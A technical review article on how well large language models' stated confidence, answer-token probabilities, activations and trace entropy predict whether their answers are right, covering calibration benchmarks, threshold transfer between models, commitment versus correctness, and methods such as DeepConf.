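Tests of commercial models rarely compare matched reasoning and general-purpose models. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six commercial models 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Each model first explained and chose an answer. In a second request, the researchers showed the model that answer and asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

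| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

The developer's training seems to matter at least as much as the type of model, as it did for hallucination rates. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, came last, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came first, probably answered without reasoning too. Claude models of its generation reason only on request, and the study mentions no such request. Gemini 2.5 was nearly as accurate as GPT-5, but its ECE was one and a half times as large.

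The ECE varied more between subjects than between the best and worst models. Averaged over the six models, it ranged from 0.041 for skin conditions to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. A hospital that checked a model's confidence on dermatology questions would therefore learn little about how far to trust its confidence on public health questions.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes somewhat newer models. It uses 200 original four-option questions, kept private so that no model could have trained on them. Some need spatial reasoning or exact arithmetic. Others ask for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something a model could hardly know, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A model that guesses at random and always states 25% confidence would have an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and five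 of the 15 models did worse.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, close to the 0.105 scored by a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367, although it was among the newest models. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. As in Mei and colleagues' tests, reasoning beyond the minimum helped only up to a point. But the Brier score also improves with accuracy, so GPT-5's gain from low to standard effort doesn't prove that it got better at judging its answers.

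Forecasting is harder still, because the answer doesn't exist yet when the model's training ends. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don’t Know?* (2025) used questions from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. GPT-5.2 at its extra-high effort setting was right 65.3% of the time with an ECE of 0.395, while Claude Opus 4.5 was right 69.3% of the time with an ECE of 0.120. Across the models tested, answers with a stated confidence above 90% were wrong 27% of the time on average. The study concludes that extra reasoning worsens calibration, but GPT-5.2's ECE is notably higher than that of other developers' models, not that of GPT-5.2 with less reasoning, so any other difference between the developers' models could be the cause.

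None of these three studies covers the GPT-6 models or Anthropic's Claude 5 generation, so applying their results to those models would require new tests.

### Moving a threshold from one model to another

A confidence threshold that works well for one model is risky to reuse with another. In Yoon and colleagues' TriviaQA results, more than 80% of Qwen2.5-Instruct's answers fell in two confidence bins, 85% and 95%. R1-Distill's answers were spread over more of the scale, though rarely below 55%, and above 60% its confidence closely matched its accuracy.

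The invented figures below follow the same pattern for two models that each get 75 of 100 questions right. The general-purpose model has an ECE of 0.13, like Qwen2.5-Instruct, and the reasoning model is perfectly calibrated.

| Stated confidence | General-purpose model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 answers, 42 right | 20 answers, 19 right |
| 85% | 40 answers, 27 right | 20 answers, 17 right |
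| 75% | none | 20 answers, 15 right |
| 65% | 10 answers, 6 right | 20 answers, 13 right |
| 55% | none | 20 answers, 11 right |

Suppose the caller tunes the threshold to 95% on the general-purpose model. This keeps 50 answers, of which 8 are wrong, an error rate of 16%. After a switch to the reasoning model, the same threshold keeps only 20 answers, of which 1 is wrong, so the caller has to send 80 questions to a person instead of 50. Lowering the threshold to 75% for the reasoning model would have kept 60 answers with an error rate of 15%.

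Switching from the reasoning model to the general-purpose model is more dangerous than the reverse. A threshold of 75% that worked well on the reasoning model keeps 90 of the general-purpose model's answers, and 21 of those are wrong. The error rate rises from 15% to 23%, and the caller can't detect this increase from the stated confidence, because every answer that passes the threshold has a score of 85% or 95%.

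Keeping a fixed share of answers, say the most confident 60%, depends only on how the scores rank the answers, not on their exact values. But no cutoff on the general-purpose model's scores keeps exactly 60 answers, and the nearest options are 50 and 90. Averaging the stated confidence over several samples can give more distinct scores and so more possible cutoffs. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an extreme version of this problem on *ConfidenceBench*, where nearly all its scores were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%. Raising the threshold from 40% to 70% would have changed almost none of the answers kept. The same change would have had a real effect with Claude Opus 4.6, whose scores covered the whole range.

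A threshold can also fail when the prompt or subject changes, even if the model stays the same. When Yoon and colleagues replaced the labelled bins with bare numbers, R1-Distill's ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.184, so a threshold tuned on one prompt doesn't suit the other. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), the ECE of the reasoning model Qwen3-14B differed by subject, at 0.178 on one group of factual questions and 0.542 on another.

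A hybrid model that decides when to reason may produce both patterns of confidence in one stream of answers. A score of 85% could then correspond to a different likelihood of being correct depending on whether the model reasoned or answered directly. Where the response shows whether the model reasoned, the caller can grade a sample of each type of answer and set a separate threshold for each.

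## What stated confidence responds to

Stated confidence could reflect how likely a model is to keep its answer, although a caller who sets a threshold on it treats it as an estimate of the chance that the answer is right. Suppose a model gives the wrong year for a treaty with 90% confidence, then keeps that answer when given the chance to withdraw it. The 90% was far too high as an estimate of correctness but about right as a prediction that the model would keep its answer.

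On the estimate account, stated confidence combines the model's evidence that its answer is right with random noise. On the commitment account, it also includes a component that affects how willing the model is to stand by the answer but is unrelated to whether the answer is right. The difference matters to a caller because averaging several ratings would remove much of the noise but not the commitment component.

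### Answering first and committing later

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind tests the two accounts with a design borrowed from animal experiments. In those experiments, a rat chooses left or right by smell, then either waits for a reward or gives up and starts again.

The language model first answers a question. In a second request, it sees the question and its answer, and rates how likely the answer is to be right by choosing one of ten phrases. In a third request, it sees the question and answer again and either commits the answer to a fictitious user or abstains. Reasoning models also see their reasoning trace in the second and third requests. Nothing before the third request mentions the decision, so the model can't adjust its rating to fit it.

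Four general-purpose models took a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA and part of MMLU-Pro. Four reasoning models took these two tests, a hard subset of SuperGPQA, and Humanity's Last Exam. Kumaran then calculated two AUROCs from the same ratings. One measures how well they separate right answers from wrong ones, and the other how well they separate the answers a model commits to from the ones it withholds. The difference is the gap:

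gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness

The median gap was +0.13 for the general-purpose models and +0.16 for the reasoning models, which is not a significant difference. The gap was positive in all eight combinations of general-purpose model and test, and in 15 of the 16 combinations of reasoning model and test. The table shows some of these combinations, with gaps calculated before rounding.

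| Model | Test | Correctness | Decision | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning off | SimpleQA | 0.53 | 0.80 | +0.26 |
| GPT-4o | SimpleQA | 0.59 | 0.71 | +0.12 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning off | SimpleQA | 0.56 | 0.65 | +0.10 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning on | SimpleQA | 0.54 | 0.69 | +0.16 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning off | MMLU-Pro | 0.64 | 0.69 | +0.05 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning on | MMLU-Pro | 0.70 | 0.88 | +0.18 |
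| GPT-oss-120B | MMLU-Pro | 0.77 | 0.96 | +0.19 |

Qwen3-235B is the only model in both groups. Its gap was larger with reasoning on in both tests, but the margins of error overlap.

Every model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones on every test, so the decisions to abstain were related to correctness. Some were still poor, as GPT-4o withheld 85% of its wrong SimpleQA answers but also 65% of its right ones. The prompt caused part of this abstention by warning that some questions had no correct option and that it was better to be safe than sorry. Without the warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%. The warning doesn't explain the gaps between the withholding rates for wrong and right answers, which remained after it was removed, with a median of +0.16 across the general-purpose models.

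### Why a gap is not enough

A positive gap doesn't favor either account, because any graded score used to make a yes-or-no decision tends to produce one. Model B from the ten-question example gave 0.9 to seven answers and 0.5 to three, and had a correctness AUROC of 0.76. If it commits to every answer rated above 0.7 and withholds the rest, its ratings predict its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The gap is then +0.24, even though the ratings are only an imperfect estimate of correctness.

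To get around this, Kumaran removed from stated confidence whatever it shared with answer-token probability, which stood in for the model's evidence. For each general-purpose model and test, Kumaran fitted a straight line to predict stated confidence from answer-token probability. The remainder is the actual rating minus the predicted one, so if the line predicts 75% and the model states 90%, the remainder is +15. Kumaran argues that on the estimate account, the remainder is pure noise and should predict neither correctness nor the decision. On the commitment account, it should predict the decision but not correctness.

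The results below are medians over the eight general-purpose combinations. The second row shows the result of the reverse procedure, which removes from answer-token probability whatever it shares with stated confidence.

| What remains of | AUROC for correctness | AUROC for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Answer-token probability | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The remainder of stated confidence predicted the decision but not correctness, as the commitment account requires. It did not predict the decision reliably better than the remainder of answer-token probability did. The two signals differed clearly only in how well they predicted correctness.

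The argument has a weak point, however, because noise can also predict the decision. Suppose two answers have the same evidence behind them, but noise raises one rating to 80% and lowers the other to 60%. If the model commits to answers rated above 70%, it keeps the first and withholds the second. The remainders, +10 and −10, then predict the decision perfectly but do not predict correctness. Kumaran's prediction for the estimate account holds only if the noise affects the rating but not the decision.

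The rating and the decision came from separate requests, so random variation within one request can't explain the result. Something other than the evidence in the token probabilities must affect both. It could be a readiness to commit or a persistent mistake about the chance of being right, such as overrating every answer on a familiar subject, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

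The fall to 0.49 may also exaggerate how little the remainder has to do with correctness. Models give many answers the same rating, and among tied answers the subtraction ranks those with the highest token probabilities last. This can push the remainder's AUROC for correctness below 0.5, a result that Kumaran treats as strong evidence against the estimate account. In the most extreme case, Gemma 4 was asked for a numerical rating on MMLU-Pro and gave 100 for nearly 99% of its answers. The remainder's AUROC was about 0.21, almost exactly what you would get by reversing the ranking from answer-token probability, which had an AUROC of 0.79. The same effect lowers the remainder's AUROC for the decision, so the finding that the remainder predicts the decision is safer than the finding that it doesn't predict correctness.

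### Answer-token probability in the two kinds of model

In all eight general-purpose combinations, answer-token probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. Its AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for stated confidence. The gap for answer-token probability was close to zero, meaning it predicted the later decision about as well as it predicted correctness.

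*The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) gives further reason to treat this probability as a measure of evidence. The researchers gave models simple choices between two options, such as which of two patches in a picture had the higher contrast, and varied the difficulty. An easy picture usually gives a model strong evidence for the right option, so the model should favor that option heavily, and any wrong choice should be by a narrow margin. The models' scores for the two options followed this pattern in nearly every case, including questions about which of two cities had more people. The full pattern didn't appear in harder questions about blurred scenes, where the researchers couldn't say exactly what the evidence was.

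In reasoning models, answer-token probability loses its advantage over stated confidence. Stated confidence had the higher correctness AUROC in four of the seven reasoning combinations where Kumaran had answer-token probabilities.

| Test | Gemini 3 Flash, stated | Gemini 3 Flash, token | Qwen3-235B, stated | Qwen3-235B, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
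| SuperGPQA, hard | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.63 | not available |

Most of these differences are small, but for Qwen3-235B on MMLU-Pro, the better signal clearly depended on whether reasoning was on. With reasoning off, answer-token probability scored 0.71 and stated confidence scored 0.64. With reasoning on, they scored 0.54 and 0.70. A caller who turns on this model's reasoning for similar exam questions should therefore switch from answer-token probability to stated confidence.

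A reasoning model's trace usually all but determines its answer, so the answer's probability is close to 1 whether the answer is right or wrong. Kumaran tried to avoid this by reading the probability after only 95% of the trace. On SuperGPQA that was too early, and the probability was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so Kumaran read it after the complete trace instead. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) finds that in models that interpret images, answer-token probability after reasoning increasingly reflects commitment to the model's own trace. If the same is true of text, the probability meant to represent evidence also partly reflects commitment.

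The commitment account therefore has much less support in reasoning models than in general-purpose ones. Kumaran removed the parts of stated confidence that could be predicted from answer-token probability and from whether the answer was right. The remainder kept a median of 87% of stated confidence's power to predict the decision. But subtracting a weak signal removes little, and because correctness was also subtracted, the remainder can't be used to test whether stated confidence held extra information about correctness. The gap is well established in reasoning models, but its explanation is still uncertain.

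### Activations and steering in Gemma

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes two ways a model might produce a confidence rating: by reading off its token probabilities, or by separately evaluating how well the answer fits the question. According to a summary of the mechanistic evidence in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), a model computes its confidence while generating the answer, stores it in the activations (the numbers a network computes at each token) beside the answer, and retrieves it when asked. The stored values account for variation in stated confidence that token probabilities don't.

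Kumaran examined the same point in Gemma 4 31B, just after the answer and before any mention of abstaining. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations fitted to predict some outcome, predicted the later decision about whether to abstain with an AUROC of 0.94. A second probe, fitted to predict correctness, reached only 0.66. The two probes used almost unrelated directions in the activations. At the end of the question, their AUROCs were only 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the information about the decision appeared with the answer. Gemma 3 27B gave similar results after the answer, at 0.95 and 0.64.

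This difference is not strong support for the commitment account, because both accounts predict a difference of this kind. The network makes the decision from much the same text it has just processed, so its activations could in principle predict the decision perfectly, whereas correctness depends on facts the network may never have learned. A model with a genuine but faulty estimate of correctness would therefore also have activations that predicted its decisions better than they predicted the truth.

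To test for cause and effect, Kumaran changed Gemma 4's activations as it made the decision, a technique called steering. Kumaran computed a direction for stated confidence by subtracting the average activations for low-confidence answers from those for high-confidence answers, then removed the part that overlapped with a similar direction for answer-token probability. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 abstained on only 15% of SimpleQA questions without steering. Steering along the direction for answer-token probability also changed the abstention rate.

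Stated confidence and the decision to abstain therefore seem to share a cause beyond token probability, at least in one general-purpose model on one test. Kumaran didn't repeat the steering in Gemma 3, where the two directions were too similar to separate. The steering doesn't identify the shared cause either, because lowering a model's estimate of its chance of being right should also make it abstain more.

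### When the same model makes the decision

Asking a model whether to show its answer to a user is similar to asking how sure it is. Both replies come from the same network processing the same answer, so they should agree with each other more than either agrees with the facts. A person with a vivid but false memory would probably also claim to be sure of it and be willing to repeat it. Because the user was fictitious, committing to a wrong answer had no consequences, so the decision whether to show the answer may have been little more than a second confidence rating with two options.

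There is some evidence that stated confidence is also linked to decisions other than abstaining. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), models chose between their own knowledge and a distractor that conflicted with it. They were more likely to follow the distractor when their stated confidence was lower. The correlation was weak, with an absolute value of about 0.16 to 0.23 in the six of eight models where it was significant.

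Penalizing wrong answers seems to produce the opposite result. In the penalty test by Wang and colleagues, models almost never abstained, and at high penalties only 12% to 62% of their decisions on Humanity's Last Exam were consistent with their stated confidence. But the two studies measure different things. Kumaran's AUROC measures whether the answers a model withholds have lower ratings than the ones it keeps, while Wang and colleagues measure whether the model uses the right confidence threshold for a given penalty. A model can therefore rank its answers consistently and still use a threshold that is far from the right one.

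One of the picture experiments by Kumaran and colleagues shows that a model can identify its more reliable answers and still withhold too many others. They told the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-VL 7B to withhold its answer unless it had at least a 60% chance of being right. The answers it gave were 99.95% correct, and its choices about which to withhold closely matched a rule of withholding those with the narrowest margins between the two options. But it withheld 88% of its answers, and 91% of those were right.

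Stated confidence also stayed flat in Wang and colleagues' test as the penalty for mistakes rose. An estimate of correctness should stay flat, because the penalty doesn't change whether the answer is right. A measure of readiness to commit should fall as the penalty rises, but the models' decisions hardly changed either, so there was little change in readiness for the ratings to reflect. A test in which models did respond to the penalty would better distinguish between these two explanations.

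A third possibility is that stated confidence mostly reflects how hard a question looks to models in general. Moran (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, collected yes-or-no confidence judgments from 20 models on six benchmarks and checked whether models that differed in confidence also differed in performance. When questions on which all the models agreed were removed, the relationship between confidence and performance collapsed. Mathematics was an apparent exception, only because reasoning models tried to solve the problem when asked how confident they were. This third possibility would help explain why stated confidence predicts correctness so weakly. It doesn't easily explain the link with commitment, because controlling for question difficulty barely weakened that link in Kumaran's data on general-purpose models.

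*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* accepts Kumaran's interpretation and concludes that stated confidence measures the wrong thing, so rescaling it isn't enough. Callers can decide whether to use the signal without settling that question, by checking its AUROC for correctness, which was between 0.54 and 0.78 in the reasoning models. But they shouldn't treat a model's willingness to stand by an answer as independent confirmation of its stated confidence.

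### Doubts in the trace

In reasoning models, the trace may explain part of the gap. It was in context both when the model rated its confidence and when the model chose whether to answer or abstain, so a hedge such as "I'm not certain" could lower the rating and make abstaining more likely, even if the answer was right. Hedges do affect stated confidence. When Yoon and colleagues cut them from R1-Distill's traces, the model's ratings changed and it became more overconfident.

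Some traces also state the model's confidence as a number. In an example from *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Qwen3-14B named York as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, wrote that it wasn't entirely certain, put its confidence at around 85%, and gave 85 again at the end. The correct answer was Glasgow, so the agreement between the two numbers didn't show that either was right. ConfTuner, a training method that adjusts only the final confidence, does nothing to keep a number in the trace consistent with it.

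Doubts expressed in words are harder to match with a number. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model to rate how decisive each step of a trace sounded, from 0 to 1, and compared the ratings with estimates of the tested model's internal confidence. One estimate uses only token probabilities, and another combines them with the network's activations. The paper tested two small general-purpose models before and after they were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces. These are the results on SuperGPQA.

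| Model | Decisiveness of wording | Internal confidence, token probabilities | Internal confidence, with activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 → 0.46 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.84 → 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.96 → 0.58 | 0.91 → 0.82 | 0.91 → 0.93 |

Both models sounded far more hesitant after the training, but their internal confidence barely fell or even rose. They seem to have picked up DeepSeek-R1's hesitant style. Prompting reasoning models to express their confidence faithfully made almost no difference.

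The size of the mismatch depends on how internal confidence is measured. Across the reasoning models in the main study, the decisiveness of a whole trace correlated at 0.63 with the estimate from token probabilities, but at only 0.10 with an estimate from resampling each step. The comparison also treats decisiveness and internal confidence as being on the same scale, so a model that hedges heavily throughout looks unfaithful even if it hedges most where it is least sure. Gani and colleagues compared the wording with internal confidence, not with correctness, so a hesitant trace could still be a useful sign that the answer is wrong.

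## Token probabilities and internal activations

Gani and colleagues estimated a model's internal confidence from its token probabilities and activations. A caller with access to these numbers can also use them as reliability signals without asking the model anything. How well they work depends heavily on whether the model answered immediately or reasoned first.

### Reading the answer token

APIs normally return the natural logarithm of the answer token's probability, so a programmer who receives −0.105 calculates e^(−0.105) and gets 0.90.

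Suppose a model must answer a four-option question with a single letter, and it assigns probabilities of 0.70 to A, 0.20 to B, 0.07 to C and 0.03 to D. If it writes A, the answer-token probability is 0.70. The model writes nothing before the answer, so any uncertainty about which option to choose has to appear in these four probabilities.

Answers of several tokens are harder to score. If a model writes 417 as three digits with probabilities 0.99, 0.60 and 0.99, the product is 0.59 and the average is 0.86, but the average hides the middle digit's low probability. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the minimum, here 0.60, because one wrong digit makes the whole number wrong. A model may also divide its probability between wordings, such as "Vienna" and "It's Vienna", so each wording can have a low probability even when the answer itself has a high one. Single-letter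 answers avoid both problems, and many calibration tests use them.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

The best-known calibration result for token probabilities comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, GPT-4's ECE was 0.007 after pretraining and 0.074 after post-training, which included reinforcement learning from human feedback. The two versions did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, so a change in accuracy probably doesn't explain the difference.

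Both figures look better than they would under the usual method, which bins only the probability of the chosen option. OpenAI binned the probabilities of all four options. Most rejected options have a probability near zero and are nearly always wrong, so they add many small gaps between probability and accuracy to the average. The two figures can be compared with each other but not with the ECEs for stated confidence.

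A short calculation shows why post-training can have this effect. Suppose that on questions of a certain kind, A is right 70% of the time and B 30%, and let x be the probability that the model gives to A. Pretraining rewards the model for predicting the next token well, which means maximizing

0.7 log x + 0.3 log(1 − x)

This is highest at x = 0.7, the true frequency. Now suppose that the model instead earns 1 point for each right answer. Its expected reward is

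0.7x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.3 + 0.4x

which keeps rising until x = 1. Training on the reward therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, while the chance that A is right stays at 0.7. In practice, developers limit how far this training can move a model, so the probabilities don't all reach 1.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026), the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-8B was more accurate than the pretrained version on a revised MMLU (82.5% against 77.2%), but its ECE was higher (0.127 against 0.031). Its Brier score was also worse, despite the higher accuracy. In two other pairs of pretrained and instruction-tuned models, the ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.25 and from 0.05 to 0.17.

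Many probabilities are also at the top of the scale. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o mini gave its answer a probability of 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. No threshold can separate answers tied at 1.0. The miscalibration is easier to fix. After the researchers rescaled the probabilities, GPT-4o's ECE was at most 0.048 on any benchmark.

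Even without rescaling, the error varies greatly between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time when it gave its answer a probability of about 0.96, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

### Why a long trace hides the uncertainty

A reasoning model could write many different traces for the same question, and they may lead to different answers. The probability that it gives answer a to question q is a sum over all of them:

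P(a | q) = sum over traces t of P(t | q) × P(a | q, t)

P(t | q) is the chance that the model writes trace t for question q, and P(a | q, t) is the chance that it gives answer a after writing that trace. When the model answers directly, without a trace, the answer token's probability is P(a | q). After a trace, the token's probability is P(a | q, t), which applies only to the trace the model wrote.

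Suppose there are only three possible traces.

| Trace | Chance of writing it | Answer it leads to | Final-token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | A | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.3 | A | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.2 | B | 0.99 |

The first two traces contribute 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.99 = 0.792 to the probability of A. The third adds at most 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, so the total is about 0.79. But a caller who reads the final token's probability sees 0.99 every time, because nearly all the uncertainty was in which trace the model would write, and that is decided before the final token. In about one run in five, the model writes the third trace and answers B, also at 0.99. If A is correct, the right and wrong answers have identical scores and the AUROC is 0.5.

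The 0.79 is how often the model would answer A, not the chance that A is right. A model that made the same mistake in every trace would give a wrong answer nearly every time. Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible traces for a real question, but a caller can estimate the sum by measuring agreement, which means sampling several traces and counting the answers.

Real traces don't always settle the answer so completely, so answer-token probabilities sometimes remain informative. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested reasoning models that interpret images. The entropy of the answer tokens, which measures how spread out their probabilities are, predicted hallucinations no better than chance in the Qwen models (AUROC 0.492) but reached 0.716 in the GLM models. Entropy over the reasoning trace did better in both, at 0.647 and 0.759. *The Cost of Reasoning* found that reasoning usually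 made models of this kind more accurate while making their answer-token probabilities worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. In Kumaran's tests of text models, answer-token probability was still somewhat informative after reasoning.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same Qwen3-8B weights with reasoning off and on. A high answer-token probability predicted a right answer with reasoning off and a wrong one with reasoning on. The three-trace argument explains why the signal would become useless, but not why it would reverse. Kumaran's results showed no reversal, so it may be specific to some models or tests. Even so, a caller who changes the reasoning setting should check that a higher probability still predicts a right answer.

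General-purpose models have the same problem if they explain before they answer. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), models acting as judges had to fill in a reasoning field and then a verdict field. The probabilities of the verdict token were uninformative because the verdict only copied a decision the model had already made in its reasoning. Asking for the answer before the explanation would keep the signal, but the model would lose any accuracy it gains by working through the problem first.

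The probability can also be read before the trace ends. The method in *Certainty-Guided Reasoning* interrupts the trace, adds a fixed phrase that introduces an answer, and reads the probabilities of the answer tokens that follow. It uses these probabilities to decide whether the model can stop reasoning.

Changes in a model's uncertainty during reasoning may be more useful than a single early reading. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) estimated how uncertain a model was about its final answer after each reasoning step. This uncertainty fell consistently for 73.7% of answers, and keeping only those raised accuracy by 5.8 percentage points. Selecting answers by uncertainty at the last step raised accuracy by only 2.2 points. Token probabilities became worse calibrated as the reasoning went on, with expected calibration error rising from 0.186 at the first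 step to 0.312 at the eighth.

### Entropy across the trace

If the final token no longer shows the uncertainty, the tokens of the trace might. Researchers usually measure this with entropy:

H = −(sum over tokens of p × log₂ p)

If two possible next tokens each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit. If one has 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is about 0.08 bits. The sequence entropy of a reply is the average of this entropy over all its tokens.

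Sharma and Chopra (2025) claim in *Think Just Enough* that sequence entropy indicates whether an answer is right in reasoning models but not in Llama 3.3 70B, a general-purpose model. They calculated it from the 20 most probable tokens at each position. The table gives their results on the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. Cohen's d is the difference between the average entropy of right and wrong answers, divided by the typical spread within each group. The last column converts d to an approximate AUROC, assuming that both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

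| Model | Entropy, right answers | Entropy, wrong answers | Cohen's d (size) | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.576 | 0.728 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.864 | 1.025 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.403 | 0.558 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.242 | 0.255 | 0.19 | 0.55 |

Only two of the three models with a useful signal are reasoning models. The third, the Qwen3 model, is an instruction-tuned release with no thinking mode, though it can write long solutions. Its result suggests that the signal doesn't depend on a separate reasoning mode. Llama, the general-purpose model without a useful signal, also comes from a different family and was evaluated on only this one test, so something other than its lack of reasoning training could explain its result.

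The effects were larger in competition mathematics, but those tests have only 30 problems each. For GPT-OSS-120B, Cohen's d was 1.72 on the 2024 AIME and 0.66 on the 2025 AIME. The model got only about four of the 2024 problems wrong, too few for a reliable estimate.

Two other studies measure how entropy changes over a trace instead of its average level. *ERR+* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that entropy falls more often and more sharply in correct traces than in incorrect ones. The evidence is a set of smoothed curves from the 2024 AIME, averaged over many traces, which decline more steeply for correct traces. The curves don't show how well this pattern would distinguish an individual right answer from a wrong one. The researchers used the finding to design a training reward, which they gave only to traces with correct answers because a sharp fall in entropy doesn't prove that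 a step was right.

Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, tested a similar pattern as a way to choose among answers. They sampled five traces per question and kept the one whose entropy had the fewest abrupt jumps between steps. On the 2025 AIME, this raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy from 40% to 53%, compared with 48% for choosing the trace with the lowest average entropy. With Qwen3-8B, the smoothest trace was right 69% of the time, only slightly above the 67% average, and choosing the lowest-entropy trace reduced accuracy to 60%. Because the method counts jumps, it also selects for traces with fewer steps, so some of the gain may come from choosing shorter traces.

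High entropy doesn't always mean doubt about the substance. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, point out that the next token involves up to three choices: whether to write a connective such as "wait" or "thus", which connective to write, and what content to write otherwise. If s is the total probability of all the connectives and formatting tokens, entropy splits exactly into three parts:

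H = H(connective or content) + s × H(which connective) + (1 − s) × H(which content)

Suppose a model has finished a calculation and has a 50% chance of stating the total, which would always be 12, and a 50% chance of writing one of four equally likely connectives. The entropy is 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 bits. At another position, the model will write either 12 or 7 with equal probability, so the entropy is only 1 bit. The entropy is twice as high at the first position, although only the choice at the second could change the result.

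In models trained heavily on mathematics or on reasoning traces, connectives and formatting accounted for 26% to 41% of the positions with the highest entropy, compared with at most 3% in GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of pretrained models. Differences in average entropy between two kinds of model may therefore partly reflect how they use connectives. Papamichalis and Ruane also found that the choice of connective can affect what comes next, so ignoring these tokens would discard some information.

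Averaging over the whole trace can also hide useful information that is concentrated in one place. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that entropy rises where an error begins and stays higher in the faulty segments that follow. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) describes a "commitment point", after which further uncertainty is a weak predictor of whether the final answer will be wrong. Both results suggest looking for the worst part of a trace, as DeepConf does.

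### DeepConf

DeepConf, from Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, uses token probabilities to decide which of many traces should count in a vote. It scores each position by taking the k most probable tokens and averaging their negative log-probabilities:

token confidence = −(1/k) × (sum of log p over the k most probable tokens)

A high value indicates high confidence, despite the minus sign in the formula. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.69. The first value is higher because the logarithm of 0.01 is far below zero.

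The method then averages token confidence over a sliding window, typically of 2,048 tokens. A trace's score can be its lowest window average, the mean of its lowest 10% of window averages, or the average over its last 2,048 tokens, called tail confidence. In the offline version, the caller generates all the traces, keeps the highest-scoring 10% or 90%, and takes a vote weighted by confidence. These are some results with 512 traces per question.

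| Model and test | One trace | Ordinary majority vote | Vote among top 10% by tail confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 76.9% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 51.9% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

DeepConf gained 14 points in one case and lost 4 in another. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to traces that are confident but wrong, which have more influence over the vote after strict filtering. Keeping 90% of the traces is safer but usually changes little.

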